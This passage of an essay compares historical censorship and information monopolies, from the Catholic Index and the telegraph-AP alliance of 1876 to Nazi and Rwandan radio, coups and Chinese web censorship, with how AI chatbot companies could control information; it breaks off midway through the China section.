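An author banned in one city could still publish if a printer in another was willing. After the Paris lists, part of the book trade moved to Lyon and other provincial cities, where the Paris theologians could not enforce their rules. Presses in Holland also printed more. The University of Oregon's *Catholic Reformation* gives the example of a popular Spanish prayer book of 1560, which censors in Spain had forbidden.

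People who supplied such books had to smuggle them past inspectors or disguise where they came from. The Index banned all of Machiavelli's works in 1559. In 1584 the London printer John Wolfe published *The Prince* and *Discourses* in Italian, with a title page that falsely gave Palermo as the place of printing. Notre Dame's account notes that a missing printer's name often made inquisitors suspicious, so a false name was safer than none. But two Antwerp printers who knew the Spanish market well could not get around the tighter controls of the late 1550s, according to Reading Religion's *Church, Censorship and Reform in the Early Modern Hapsburg Netherlands*.

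The list also drew attention to the books it banned. Thomas James, the first librarian of Oxford's Bodleian Library, recommended the Church's lists of expurgated books as a guide to what was worth collecting. In 1601 a Protestant printer in France republished Spain's list of expurgations, with an introduction that mocked the censors for cutting harmless passages.

By the seventeenth century, people with time and money could obtain most texts, according to *The Index of Prohibited Books makes a fine reading list*, The Spectator's review of a recent history by Robin Vose. In *Forbidden Knowledge*, Marcus (2020) found banned medical books in physicians' collections, in public libraries and on the second-hand market. Banned books could circulate in these ways even though printing had fallen. A physician in Padua could get a licence or pay a smuggler's price, while a shopkeeper who read only Italian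 may never have seen the book.

No surveys record what sixteenth-century readers believed. Becker and colleagues used place names as a rough guide to religious feeling and found that lists generally had more effect in areas where more places were named after saints. Printers there may have agreed with the bans, but bishops may also have enforced them more strictly. The evidence that the Index reduced open printing is therefore much better than the evidence that it changed anyone's mind. Its role in keeping Italy and Spain Catholic also can't be separated from that of the Inquisition's trials and the rulers who supported them.

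### English licensing and Milton's objection

Protestant England censored books too, but it gave businesses a reason to help. In 1557 Queen Mary, who was Catholic, chartered the Stationers' Company, the London guild of printers and booksellers. Its members gained a near-monopoly on printing and the power to search for illegal presses, and Mary's Protestant successors kept the arrangement. Every unlicensed printer was a competitor, so the guild could protect its profits by enforcing the law. A 1586 decree confined presses to London, Oxford and Cambridge, which left far fewer places to inspect than in Italy or Germany.

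This system broke down in the early 1640s, and in 1643 Parliament again required books to be licensed before printing. The poet John Milton attacked the order in *Areopagitica* (1644), which he published without a licence. He argued that licensing was an invention of the Inquisition and could not work, because ideas spread in many ways besides books. He added that capable people would refuse the dull work of reading every manuscript and leave the decisions to ignorant ones. He also thought that people find truth by testing it against error, and that someone who believes a true doctrine only because a minister told him to is still a kind of heretic.

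Milton would not extend tolerance to Catholicism, and he accepted that the state could punish a harmful book after publication. He objected mainly to letting an official block a book before the public could read it.

The pamphlet did not persuade Parliament, and licensing continued, with interruptions, until 1695, when the House of Commons let the law lapse. Members complained mostly about the Stationers' monopoly, delays to imported books and searches of private houses. Newspapers multiplied in London and then in provincial towns, although the government could still prosecute their authors for seditious libel. The Stationers' monopoly had made censorship easier to enforce, but had also given other businesses and their customers a reason to oppose it.

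### How far AI companies resemble the Church

Torkestani and Mansouri base their comparison between AI companies and the Church on the trial of Galileo. In 1616 the Church condemned the claim that the Earth moves around the Sun, and in 1633 it forced Galileo to renounce that claim and banned his *Dialogue*. Torkestani and Mansouri argue that in both cases a few people decide what counts as acceptable knowledge and everyone else has little say. Both also claim an authority that is hard to challenge, the Church by appealing to God and the companies by appealing to technical objectivity.

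These similarities are real, but so general that they would fit many large institutions. Most of the paper's modern evidence also concerns social media platforms that remove posts. A platform that removes posts under a published rule is more like the Index than a developer that changes a chatbot's answers is.

Torkestani and Mansouri recognise that visibility is an important difference, but they overstate how open the Church was when they contrast public heresy trials with hidden moderation. Inquisitors questioned suspects in secret. The Church did publish its list of banned books, however, so readers could know what they were missing. When a chatbot leaves out a claim, its user gets no such notice.

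Printers sometimes issued a new edition of a book with the passages the Church had forbidden already removed or rewritten. This was closer to silently editing a chatbot's answer, because the pages showed none of the ink or glue that censors left on existing copies. A suspicious reader could still compare the new edition with an older copy, but someone who doubts a chatbot's answer usually has no earlier version to check unless someone saved one.

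The Church also had to watch hundreds of presses, while only a few organisations can train a leading AI model. Open-weight models and ordinary websites partly fill the role that foreign presses played for banned authors, but they help only people who know to look for them. The Index made this easier for readers because it was a public list of what was banned.

The Church, however, had harsher penalties than an AI company does. It could confiscate a reader's books and threaten him with damnation, and it sent the philosopher Giordano Bruno to his death in 1600. An AI company can close an account under its terms of service, but the user can open another with a rival. The company cannot punish someone for reading a competitor's answers without a state's help, much as the Church needed local rulers to enforce its list.

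The Church never had enough qualified readers, a limit that AI could remove. Spain's inquisitors could not keep up with newly printed books, and Rome had to ask physicians what to cut. A company can have a model check every answer before the user sees it. Such a filter will make mistakes, and users may get around it by rewording their questions, but a large volume of new text would not overwhelm it.

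## The American telegraph and news monopoly of the 1870s

In the United States of the 1870s, two private organisations were better placed to control information than the Catholic Church had been when it tried to control hundreds of presses that belonged to other people. Western Union owned the only nationwide telegraph network. The Associated Press (AP), a group of associations through which newspapers pooled their news-gathering, supplied much of the non-local news that American papers printed. Although neither could ban a book or jail its author, together they could slant the news that reached hundreds of papers, read private messages, and refuse or delay service. A chatbot company may hold all three powers in one product, since it controls the answers, stores the conversations and can close accounts.

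### How the two businesses came to depend on each other

Before the telegraph, news travelled no faster than people did. When President Harrison died in 1841, St. Louis papers reported it nine days later (Wang, *The Electric Telegraph, News Coverage, and Political Participation*). A paper with telegraphic news could therefore beat any local rival without it. A line carried only one message at a time, so whoever controlled it could keep everyone else waiting. Blondheim (1994) argued in *News Over the Wires* that this is why the telegraph strengthened monopoly when it might have put distant newspapers on an equal footing.

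Telegraphic news was also expensive. Prescott estimated in *The Associated Press of the United States* (1860) that the dispatches in a single issue of a big-city paper would cost at least $500 at ordinary rates. A paper that came out six days a week would have paid more than $150,000 a year. Associated Press members shared one report and split the cost.

Western Union bought its two main rivals in 1866 and was allied with the Associated Press (AP) from 1867 to 1881. According to *The Master Switch* (Wu, 2010), Western Union carried no other news agency's reports. Techdirt's *The Telegraph And Natural Monopolies In Communications* explains that AP papers agreed in return to use Western Union and not to support a competing telegraph company. The deal protected both partners, because a new telegraph company could not win AP papers' business and a new agency had no national network to carry its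 reports.

Newspapers outside the arrangement could still print local news and opinion, but they had to pay ordinary rates for telegrams or wait for slower sources. In the 1880s the AP secretly agreed to supply exclusive news to some regional news brokers and shut out others, in return for a kickback.

The monopoly was never complete or secure. The AP had to keep renegotiating with Western Union, and its New York and Western associations quarreled. Some politicians wanted the Post Office to run its own telegraph, a plan that Western Union's president, William Orton, attacked in *A Letter to the Postmaster-General* (1873).

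Even so, the system had the weakness that Edmond's model identifies. Hundreds of newspapers had their own owners and editors but printed the same agency's copy, so one person at the agency could slant the news in all of them.

### William Henry Smith's campaign for Hayes

William Henry Smith, who ran the Western AP, was a former Ohio politician and a close friend of Rutherford B. Hayes, the state's Republican governor. According to The New Yorker (2017), Smith arranged the release of damaging information about Hayes's rivals before the 1876 Republican convention. In the general election, he had the Western AP promote Hayes's statements and play down those of the Democrat, Samuel Tilden. Wu adds that the AP did not report scandals about Hayes.

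Blondheim also found that the AP's coverage was extremely biased, though the agency presented itself as objective at the time. Democratic papers remained free to attack Hayes, so the AP's bias did not amount to an orthodoxy. Lasar (2011) reports that Tilden's supporters came to call the agency the "Hayessociated Press", so at least some readers noticed the bias.

### Election night

On the night of 7 November, Tilden seemed to have won, with 203 electoral votes when he needed 185. *Disputed Election* (Hoogenboom, 1995) describes how Daniel Sickles, a Republican general, stopped at the party's New York headquarters that night and saw that Hayes could still win if he carried the Pacific states and Republicans held South Carolina, Florida and Louisiana. Sickles telegraphed party leaders in those three states and Oregon, urging them to hold their states for Hayes, and by about 6 a.m. he had encouraging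 replies from two of them.

Soon afterwards John Reid, managing editor of the strongly Republican *New York Times*, arrived at the headquarters and reported that AP dispatches gave Florida and Oregon to Hayes. At 6:30 he and William Chandler, a member of the party's national committee, sent more telegrams to the doubtful states. Reid charged them to his newspaper's account, according to The Reconstruction Era's *Counting the Vote in 1876*.

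In Wu's more dramatic version, Reid rushes to the headquarters with a Western Union telegram that could decide the presidency. Wu writes that the company gave Hayes's campaign a "secret weapon" that night. History News Network takes this to mean that Western Union leaked a telegram showing the Democrats were unsure of victory.

Hoogenboom's account of the night includes no leaked telegram. Lasar, who otherwise criticizes Western Union harshly, writes that Democrats themselves asked the *Times* for results, which would have revealed their doubts without any leak. Sickles had also sent his telegrams before Reid arrived, so the Republican challenge did not depend on what Reid brought.

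### The disputed count

The result now depended on returning boards, state bodies that could throw out votes if they found fraud or intimidation. Republicans controlled the boards in all three southern states. Both parties had cheated, and Democrats had used violence to keep Black Republicans from voting. Hoogenboom gives these figures:

| State | Votes in dispute | Early count | What officials did |
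|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina | 7 | Hayes ahead by 600 to 1,000 | Board threw out two counties; Hayes kept the state |
| Florida | 4 | Tilden ahead by 94 | Board declared Hayes the winner by about 900 |
| Louisiana | 8 | Tilden ahead by 6,300 | Board threw out 15,000 votes, 13,000 of them Democratic; Hayes won by more than 3,000 |
| Oregon | 1 | Hayes ahead by more than 1,000 | Democratic governor replaced one Republican elector |

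Rival sets of electors voted in all four states. Without the 20 disputed votes, Tilden had 184 and Hayes had 165, so Hayes needed all 20 to win. Congress created a commission, which had eight Republicans and seven Democrats and gave Hayes all 20 votes. According to Wu, most historians believe Democrats accepted this in exchange for the removal of federal troops from the South.

Smith worked behind the scenes throughout. Charles Farwell, a rich Chicago merchant who was watching the Louisiana count for the Republicans, assured Smith on 22 November that all would be well. A year later Smith reminded Hayes that Farwell's wealth had "supplied the means when no other could be reached". Hoogenboom infers that Farwell probably bribed the head of the Louisiana board, who was offering the state's votes for sale. Smith's letter is good evidence that Farwell spent money, but it doesn't show who received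 it. Smith also met a Memphis editor who was trying to win over southern Democrats, and kept Hayes informed of the editor's work. A well-connected politician could have done all of this without running a news agency.

### Did Western Union share the Democrats' telegrams?

Lasar makes the more serious allegation that during the dispute Western Union secretly gave Smith the telegrams of leading Democrats, and that Smith passed the information to Hayes's camp with advice on how to proceed.

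Western Union could have shared telegrams, because it kept copies of them. According to Stanford University's *Collis P. Huntington*, the Union Pacific railroad also believed that someone was watching its telegrams in the company's New York offices. But none of this proves that the company shared anything in 1876. A copied telegram in Smith's papers, or a letter that mentioned one, would be much better evidence. Proof that Hayes's camp knew of Democratic plans would not be enough, because Smith could have learned of them from informants such as the Memphis editor.

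*Reversing the whispering gallery of Dionysius* (Jepsen, 2014) describes Congress's own demands for telegrams, which left a much clearer record. In December 1876, a committee of the Democratic-controlled House ordered Western Union's New Orleans manager to produce telegrams between Louisiana's Republican governor and national party leaders. The manager refused on Orton's instructions. The Republican-controlled Senate then demanded telegrams about an alleged Democratic payment of $8,000 for an Oregon elector. Orton resisted both demands and warned that each party had secrets that could be exposed. He therefore treated the parties evenly in public, though he could have done so while secretly helping one side.

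The House threatened to imprison Western Union's executive committee. On 19 January 1877 the committee agreed to hand over about 3,000 telegrams, the Columbus Daily Enquirer reported the next day.

Some of these telegrams did help one party, but a Senate employee seems to have been responsible. *The National Capital*, a column in the *Michigan Argus* of 7 February 1879, reported that a clerk of the Senate committee kept the suspicious-looking Democratic messages and that the rest went back to Western Union, which burned them. The clerk's selection passed through several Republicans to the *New York Tribune*, which published it in October 1878. The telegrams showed that Democratic agents had tried to buy electoral votes, while any similar Republican messages had been burned. The column gives no source.

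The messages were in cipher. Chandler tried to read them and failed, and two experts at the *Tribune* then spent weeks finding the key. So even if Western Union had passed on the Democrats' most sensitive telegrams during the dispute, Republicans might not have been able to read them in time.

### Did any of this change the result?

If the two companies affected the outcome, they most likely did so through slanted news. Hayes won by one electoral vote, so he would have lost the presidency without South Carolina, where 300 to 500 voters switching sides could have changed the result. Smith's efforts may have mattered even more at the Republican convention, where Hayes won the nomination only on the seventh ballot. But with margins this small, almost any factor could have been decisive, and nobody has measured the effect of AP coverage. Tilden won the national popular vote by about 250,000,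 so AP coverage did not give Hayes a majority.

Stolen messages would have been less useful. They might have told Republicans which Democrats were ready to give in, but officials and commissioners settled the count, and most of them were already Republicans. Jepsen concludes that even the public fight over telegrams had little effect on the result.

Western Union did not shut the Democrats out either. Their agents negotiated over bribes on its wires, which suggests the party could still use the telegraph to organise. A newspaper item headed *Telegraph Agents* reports that earlier in the decade Louisiana's governor, Henry Warmoth, who left office in 1872, accused New Orleans operators of delaying dispatches and sending partisan reports. Orton asked a congressional committee to investigate. If the charge was true, it would be an example of denying opponents a channel, but it concerned an earlier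 dispute.

### Common-carrier duties

Telegraph companies had some of the duties of a common carrier, which must serve all customers on equal terms, so Wu is only partly right that people at the time considered the principle inapplicable to Western Union. Cooley (1879), in *Inviolability of Telegraphic Correspondence*, noted that state laws usually required operators to send messages in the order they received them. An Indiana court had ruled that they could not refuse a message even if its purpose was immoral. These rules protected someone sending a single telegram much more than a newspaper that wanted the AP's terms, and New York's telegraph law even let companies send news out of turn by arrangement with publishers.

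Telegraph companies later came under stronger duties. In 1901 the Supreme Court upheld damages for a Nebraska newspaper because Western Union had charged the paper more than it charged a local competitor. Congress made interstate telegraph companies common carriers under federal supervision in 1910, and in 1934 it assigned that supervision to the new Federal Communications Commission.

Under these rules, an excluded newspaper or party could demand service at a fair rate. But the rules governed only the carrier, so the AP could still send out reports that praised Hayes and ignored Tilden. For the same reason, a common-carrier rule for chatbots might stop a company from turning away its critics, but it would not make the answers fair.

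Equal service did not protect privacy either. New York had made it a crime in 1850 for an operator to disclose a telegram without consent, but customers were unlikely to discover a breach. Official demands for telegrams were also hard to resist. According to *The Legal Status of Telegrams*, a newspaper article of the time, the House Judiciary Committee saw no limit on Congress's power to make them. Missouri's Supreme Court ruled in 1880 that court orders for telegrams had to be more specific, and other states followed. The 1934 law banned wiretapping without a warrant, but from 1940 the FBI tapped telephones anyway, arguing that it could listen as long as it did not divulge what it heard.

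### The Supreme Court and the AP in 1945

By the 1940s the AP had competitors, but each member could still block a local rival from joining. The legal scholar Daniel Crane explains in *Collaboration and Competition in Information and News During Antitrust's Formative Era* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2020) that an applicant needed the votes of four-fifths of the members, or about 960 of 1,200 newspapers, to overcome a veto. Members also could not sell AP news to outsiders. AP papers had 96% of the circulation of morning dailies.

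The *Chicago Tribune*, which opposed President Roosevelt's New Deal, used its veto against the *Chicago Sun*, a new paper that supported it. The *Sun*'s owner persuaded the Justice Department to sue the AP in 1942. The AP argued that the First Amendment protected the press from this kind of government interference.

In *Associated Press v. United States*, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the AP. Justice Hugo Black wrote that freedom to publish did not include "freedom to combine to keep others from publishing". The by-laws themselves restrained trade, so the AP could break the law without a complete monopoly. Justice Owen Roberts warned in dissent that the decision could be a first step towards state control of the press.

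The ruling removed the local veto, so a paper like the *Sun* could get AP news without the *Tribune*'s consent. But it did not break up the AP, which still chose its own stories. Opening membership gave readers more newspapers but not another national news agency, and a slanted AP report could now appear in more papers.

Black also gave news no special treatment and judged the AP by the standards that applied to makers of tiles or lumber. Judge Learned Hand, in the lower court, had argued that the public had a vital interest in receiving news from as many sources as possible. The standards Black applied were strict in 1945, but from the 1970s antitrust cases increasingly depended on prices and efficiency. As Crane points out, this shift makes it harder to bring a case against a company that controls an important source of information but gives its service away.

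## Radio in Nazi Germany and in military coups

The Associated Press could slant the news in hundreds of American papers, but rival papers kept attacking the candidate it favoured. German radio listeners had no domestic alternative after January 1933, when the Nazi party gained control of every station. Economists have estimated how radio affected voting, party membership and persecution there, which gives better evidence of how control affected belief than historians have for the Index or the telegraph. Plotters in military coups have wanted radio stations for a different reason. They need to convince other officers, often within hours, that the coup will succeed.

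### German radio before and after January 1933

Regular broadcasting began in Berlin in October 1923. Private investors held shares in the regional stations, but the Post Office owned the transmitters and collected the licence fee, and from 1926 it held a majority in the national company that oversaw the stations. Officials wanted radio to stay out of party politics, so it carried mostly music, talks and drama. From 1929 the government used it for political news that favoured its own side. The Nazis gave a few talks in 1932 but otherwise had little access to radio.

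In 1932 the conservative chancellor Franz von Papen removed the private shareholders and put the radio stations under direct state control. Earlier governments had thus centralized control of radio for their own use before Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933. He gained that control with the office and did not need to seize the network or buy out its owners.

Radio stations broadcast Hitler's speeches heavily during the five-week campaign for the election of 5 March and gave his opponents almost no airtime. Later that month a new propaganda ministry under Joseph Goebbels took charge of the stations.

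The ministry also wanted a larger audience. In August 1933 manufacturers launched a standard "people's receiver" at 76 marks, well below the price of most sets, and in 1938 they added a smaller one at 35 marks. The number of licensed sets rose from just over four million at the start of 1933 to more than ten million in 1939. Factories and restaurants set up loudspeakers for important speeches.

The cheap sets received nearby German stations well and distant ones poorly, but many could pick up foreign broadcasts after dark. On 1 September 1939, the day Germany invaded Poland, the government made it a crime to listen to foreign stations. Offenders faced prison, and those who spread what they had heard could be executed. Many Germans listened to the BBC anyway, with the volume turned down.

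### How radio affected voting

*Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) studies the effect of propaganda using the strength of the radio signal that reached each area. Comparing people who owned radios with people who did not would reveal little, because owners tended to be richer and more urban and might have voted differently anyway. Signal strength depends on a transmitter's power, its distance and the land in between. A ridge may block the signal to one of two similar towns, and there is no obvious reason for the ridge to affect politics in any other way. The comparison still has to adjust for differences such as population, because broadcasters put their transmitters near big cities.

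Adena and colleagues found that while radio carried pro-government news, the Nazi vote grew more slowly in areas with radio access. The effect reversed during the campaign of early 1933, after broadcasts had switched to favoring the Nazis.

This reversal is stronger evidence of radio's influence than either result alone. If areas with good reception had been less friendly to the Nazis for some lasting reason, a change in programmes should not have reversed the effect. But something else that changed in early 1933 could still explain part of the reversal. For example, Nazi stormtroopers were attacking opponents in the streets, and the police arrested thousands of Communists after the Reichstag fire in February. If intimidation was worse in places with good reception, fear could account for part of radio's apparent effect.

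National results also show the limits of radio's influence. The Nazi vote rose from 2.6% in 1928 to 18.3% in 1930 and 37.3% in July 1932, and almost all of that rise came while broadcasts were hostile to the party. Those broadcasts slowed the party's growth but did not stop it from becoming the largest in parliament. In March 1933, with radio, the police and the stormtroopers all working for it, the party won 43.9%, still short of a majority.

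### Party members and denunciations

Adena and colleagues also found that radio helped the Nazis enrol new members as they consolidated their dictatorship. It is harder to tell whether radio changed what those members believed. A civil servant might have joined in April 1933 because a speech persuaded him, or because the broadcasts convinced him that the Nazis would stay in power and that his career depended on joining. So many people applied that spring that the party stopped admitting most newcomers from 1 May, and older members mocked the latecomers as opportunists.

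Once the regime was secure, radio propaganda encouraged anti-Semitic acts and led more ordinary citizens to denounce Jews to the authorities. The study considered deportations of Jews as well as a sign of public hostility, the letters readers sent to *Der Stürmer*, an anti-Semitic weekly that named Jews and people who dealt with them. Deportations reflect listeners' views less directly because officials decided whom to deport, but a neighbour's denunciation could bring a family to officials' attention.

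Nazi radio was most effective where anti-Semitism had a long history, as shown by evidence such as medieval massacres of Jews and votes for anti-Semitic parties before the First World War. Where anti-Semitism had historically been low, the broadcasts reduced support for the Nazi message.

As a hypothetical example, suppose radio propaganda raises denunciations from 10 to 14 in a town with a history of anti-Semitism and lowers them from 4 to 3 in a town without one. The propaganda has pushed the two towns further apart, but someone who saw only the average, which rises by 1.5 per town, might conclude that radio had made Germans in general more anti-Semitic.

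This finding seriously weakens the idea that whoever controls a medium can make a whole population believe what they like. The Nazis had a monopoly on domestic radio, a skilled propaganda ministry and years to use them, yet their message backfired among listeners who were not inclined to accept it. A company that altered a chatbot's political answers might meet the same resistance from users who already disagreed, although an answer that looks like neutral help may provoke less resistance than a Goebbels speech did.

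But a dictatorship can do great harm without persuading most people. One neighbour can denounce a family, and the others only have to keep quiet. Propaganda that emboldens people who are already hostile may therefore be enough for the regime, even if it offends more listeners than it wins over.

### Radio in the Rwandan genocide

Between April and July 1994, extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority organised the killing of at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority, as well as many moderate Hutus. Throughout the killing, the radio station RTLM, which members of the extremist movement had founded in 1993, called for the extermination of the Tutsi. Few people could read newspapers or afford a television, so radio was most Rwandans' only source of news.

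Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, estimated how much of the violence RTLM caused. Like the German study, this one relies on terrain, because Rwanda is so hilly that one village may have reception while a nearby one has none. RTLM had a 1,000-watt transmitter on a mountain in the north-west and a 100-watt one in the capital. Software predicted the signal for every 90-metre square of the country, which gave the share of each village that RTLM could reach.

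The station's founders may have put the transmitters where they expected support. Yanagizawa-Drott therefore compared villages within the same commune, the next administrative level up, and adjusted for altitude and distance from the transmitter. The remaining differences in reception depended mostly on whether a hill blocked the signal. Villages with better reception did not differ noticeably in population density, distance to a road or the other characteristics he checked.

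He measured participation by the number of people local courts later prosecuted in each of 1,065 villages. The number was about 62% to 69% higher in a village with full coverage than in one with none. RTLM coverage in one village also increased militia violence in others within 10 kilometres, probably because militias recruited and raided across village boundaries.

He then calculated how many fewer people would have taken part without the station:

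| Type of violence | People prosecuted | Share attributed to RTLM | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organised, mostly by militias | 77,000 | 29.0% | 22,000 |
| By individuals outside such groups | 433,000 | 6.5% | 28,000 |
| Total | 510,000 | 9.9% | 51,000 |

About 16,000 of the 22,000 militia cases come from effects on neighbouring villages. The combined total is less certain than it looks, because more than half of it is individual violence, for which the statistical evidence is weaker. Courts may also have prosecuted too many people in some villages and too few in others.

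Two checks support the main result. Reception of Radio Rwanda, the much less extreme government station, had no detectable effect, so a radio signal alone does not seem to have mattered. In a survey of about 2,400 households, mothers in places with better RTLM reception reported more deaths among their children, especially sons, whom the killers had targeted more often.

### The dispute over RTLM

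The political scientist Scott Straus had already challenged the popular view of RTLM in *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2007). He examined who could hear the station and what it broadcast and when, and he interviewed perpetrators. He concluded that the station was not a primary cause of the genocide and that its effects depended on the wider situation. Most of those he interviewed said radio was not the main reason they joined. They described local leaders and young toughs who went from house to house to recruit men.

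The two accounts conflict less than they first appear to. If RTLM caused 10% of participation, the other 90% had other causes. Recruitment in person also fits the spread of militia violence between villages, since a broadcast could influence a few leaders who then mobilised men who had never heard it. Good Authority's *rhetoric and violence in the rwandan genocide ii*, a blog post about an early draft of the statistical study, adds that estimating the average effect of reception cannot disprove Straus's claim that the messages mattered only in a broader context of violence. All the villages in the data shared such a context, since the country was at war and its government wanted the killing to happen.

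Gordon Danning raised a different objection. According to FIRE, an American free-speech group, he asks in his article whether the broadcasts made listeners take part at all. He mainly argues that radio reception does not show that anyone was listening, and that researchers need to know a population's habits before they use reception as a stand-in for listening.

The criticism is fair, because Yanagizawa-Drott had no data on how many people listened to RTLM, and only about a third of households owned a radio. People could have listened at a neighbour's house or in a bar, and a few listeners could have had a large effect by recruiting others. But if very few people in the covered villages heard the station, either those listeners were extraordinarily influential or something else about the villages explains the violence. The 10% estimate is best treated as plausible but very uncertain.

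RTLM was also vulnerable to jamming. Roméo Dallaire, the commander of the UN peacekeepers, asked other countries to jam the station, and the US Department of Defense estimated that this would cost about $4 million. American officials decided against it, partly because they were concerned about Rwanda's sovereignty and free speech.

### What people want and what they expect

Propaganda can change what people want or what they expect others to do. RTLM changed what a farmer wanted if it taught him to hate his Tutsi neighbours. It changed only his expectations if he had no quarrel with them but learned from the radio that the militia would treat anyone who refused to join in as an enemy. A farmer of this second kind might have stopped as soon as he thought refusing was safe. A court that prosecuted both kinds of farmer would record them all as participants, without distinguishing their motives.

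RTLM worked on both. It called Tutsis cockroaches, and it told listeners that the new government would not punish killing or looting and that people who refused to take part would count as accomplices of the enemy. The militias and the army did kill thousands of Hutus who opposed them. An earlier version of the Rwandan study, *Propaganda and Conflict* (2012), includes a model in which broadcasts increase violence by helping people coordinate, in addition to any effect their content has on each listener.

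The data contain hints of both coordination and persuasion. Militia violence hardly changed as coverage rose from low levels, then jumped once most of a village could receive the station. Coordination could produce this pattern, because joining an attack is safer when many others are likely to join, but the estimates for different levels of coverage are imprecise. The broadcasts also had about half as much effect where the share of Hutu household heads with some primary schooling was six percentage points higher. Educated people may have been harder to persuade, but they could also learn more about what was going on from newspapers, so this result does not separate persuasion from coordination.

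Expectations can change within an hour and change back just as fast. As in the threshold models, this can happen without anyone changing their opinions. Hatred that people learned from propaganda, however, can persist after the station that broadcast it is gone.

### Singh's theory of coups

Military coups show the effect of expectations most clearly, because officers can help plotters win without wanting them to. Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others choose. Most officers learn of the plot only when the coup begins. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains that it is hard for them to tell whether the coup will succeed and extremely dangerous to pick the wrong side. Officers also strongly want to avoid a fight within the army, so they try to join whichever side they expect the others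 to join.

A simple calculation shows how this can override an officer's own preference. Suppose a battalion commander would lose 10 units of well-being by ending up on the losing side, and nothing by ending up on the winning side. He also prefers the government, so standing by it is worth 2 units to him whatever happens. If the coup has a probability p of success, he can expect −10(1 − p) from joining it and 2 − 10p from staying loyal. Joining is better for him when

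−10(1 − p) > 2 − 10p, which simplifies to p > 0.6.

If a commander puts the coup's chances at 40%, he stays loyal. If a broadcast raises his estimate to 70%, he joins, even though he still prefers the government. If ten other commanders reason the same way and hear the same broadcast, they join too, and the broadcast's claim that the army supports the coup becomes true because they believed it.

Coup plotters seize the national radio station to make success look certain. They announce that they control the country, that the armed forces are united and that resistance is pointless, even if they hold only a few buildings. The broadcast also creates common knowledge among the commanders, because each knows that the others heard it too. A chatbot under the plotters' control would not do this, because it answers each person privately. The chatbot might still help the plotters by leaving out reports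 that loyal units were fighting back.

The theory also explains why rank matters. Generals can call a meeting, issue orders and present the coup as a decision the army has already made. Sergeants and junior officers lack that authority, so they have to capture a station by force to reach the rest of the army.

### Ghana in 1979 and Moscow in 1991

Anderson (2016) notes that Ghana is the main example in Singh's book. In May 1979 a young air force officer, Jerry Rawlings, led a mutiny against the military government of General Fred Akuffo. The mutiny failed, and the government put him on trial. Early on 4 June, ordinary soldiers broke him out of custody and took him to the radio station in Accra, where he announced that the ranks had taken over.

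The rebels had no general on their side and did not control most of the army. The army commander, Major General Odartey-Wellington, organised a counter-attack, and the two sides fought over the station and broadcast rival claims about who was winning. Odartey-Wellington died in the fighting, resistance collapsed and Akuffo's government fell that day. Later that month the new rulers executed Akuffo and several other senior officers, which shows why an officer would worry so much about ending up on the losing side.

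The plotters who tried to remove the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 began with nearly every advantage. Their committee included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB. They confined Gorbachev to his holiday home in Crimea. On the morning of 19 August, state radio and television announced that he was ill and that the committee had taken charge. Tanks entered Moscow, and the committee banned most newspapers.

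But it failed to arrest Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, who climbed onto a tank outside his parliament and called for a general strike. At the committee's televised press conference that evening, its nominal leader's hands visibly shook. State television's main news programme then showed Yeltsin on the tank and people building barricades. Commanders across the country could now see, on a channel the plotters controlled, that the outcome was undecided. Some troops went over to Yeltsin, commanders avoided attacking the parliament, and on 21 August the defence minister ordered the army out of the city.

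The coordination theory explains both results better than treating a coup as a battle, which the committee should have won and Rawlings should probably have lost. But it does not explain everything about Moscow, where Soviet officers' own preferences also mattered. Some were unwilling to fire on civilians whatever they thought of the committee's chances.

### How strong the evidence is

Singh tested the theory on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed, and interviewed participants for 300 hours. Singh found that success correlated strongly with the plotters' ability to project control. Mitchell Sutton, a strategic analyst who reviewed the book, considered the data uniformly high in quality and noted that many of the interviews in Ghana were with people who had taken part in coups or watched them.

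Such a correlation may overstate how much the broadcast helped. Plotters who can capture and hold a guarded radio station are likely to be better armed and organised than those who cannot, and might have won without broadcasting. Participants' accounts could also mislead, because someone who changed sides may prefer to say that the outcome already looked settled.

Holding the station does not guarantee success either. In March 1970, rebels in the Republic of the Congo seized the radio station in Brazzaville, but the president still crushed the revolt.

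In Turkey in July 2016, soldiers forced a presenter on the state broadcaster to read a statement that the military had taken power. Soon afterwards, President Erdoğan appeared on a private channel by video call and urged people to go into the streets. Large crowds did, and the coup had failed by morning. The plotters could not make their success look certain while the president was still speaking on another channel.

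## Censorship in China, from the web to chatbots

China's government has far more channels to control than the Turkish plotters of 2016 did. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), King, Pan and Roberts collected social media posts from 1,382 Chinese websites, many of them local forums. The government makes the sites' owners do much of the censoring. Owners who leave forbidden posts up risk a fine or closure, and some sites employ as many as 1,000 censors. In Edmond's terms, this gives the government economies of scale, because officials can issue one instruction and have hundreds of companies pay to carry it out.

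Chatbot providers have worked under a similar arrangement since 2023. Researchers have had longer to study censorship on the web, and have measured both what gets removed and how uncensored news affects its readers.

### What the censors removed

A Chinese internet user faces three barriers. The Great Firewall blocks many foreign sites, such as Facebook. Keyword filters stop some posts before they appear, though users get past them with puns such as "river crab", which in Chinese sounds like "harmonious", from the official slogan "harmonious society". Finally, human censors read published posts and delete the ones they object to.

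King and colleagues studied the deletions using software that downloaded posts from the first half of 2011 before the censors reached them, then returned to each page to check whether the post was still there. Deliberate removals were easy to recognise because the sites replaced the posts with notices, some showing cartoon police officers.

About 13% of posts disappeared, most of them within a day. The researchers had sorted 85 topics by expected sensitivity, but this predicted removal only weakly. Censors removed 24% of posts on the most sensitive topics and 16% to 17% on the others. The event people were reacting to mattered more. The study identified 87 sudden surges in discussion, traced each to a real event, and compared the share of posts removed during the surge with the share removed at other times.

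When people were discussing an event linked to collective action, censors removed a share of posts on the topic that was, on average, 27 percentage points higher than usual. For example, if they usually removed 5% of posts about a town, an increase of that size would mean removing 32% while people discussed a protest there. For government policies and other news, the share removed was on average 1 and 4 points lower than usual, respectively.

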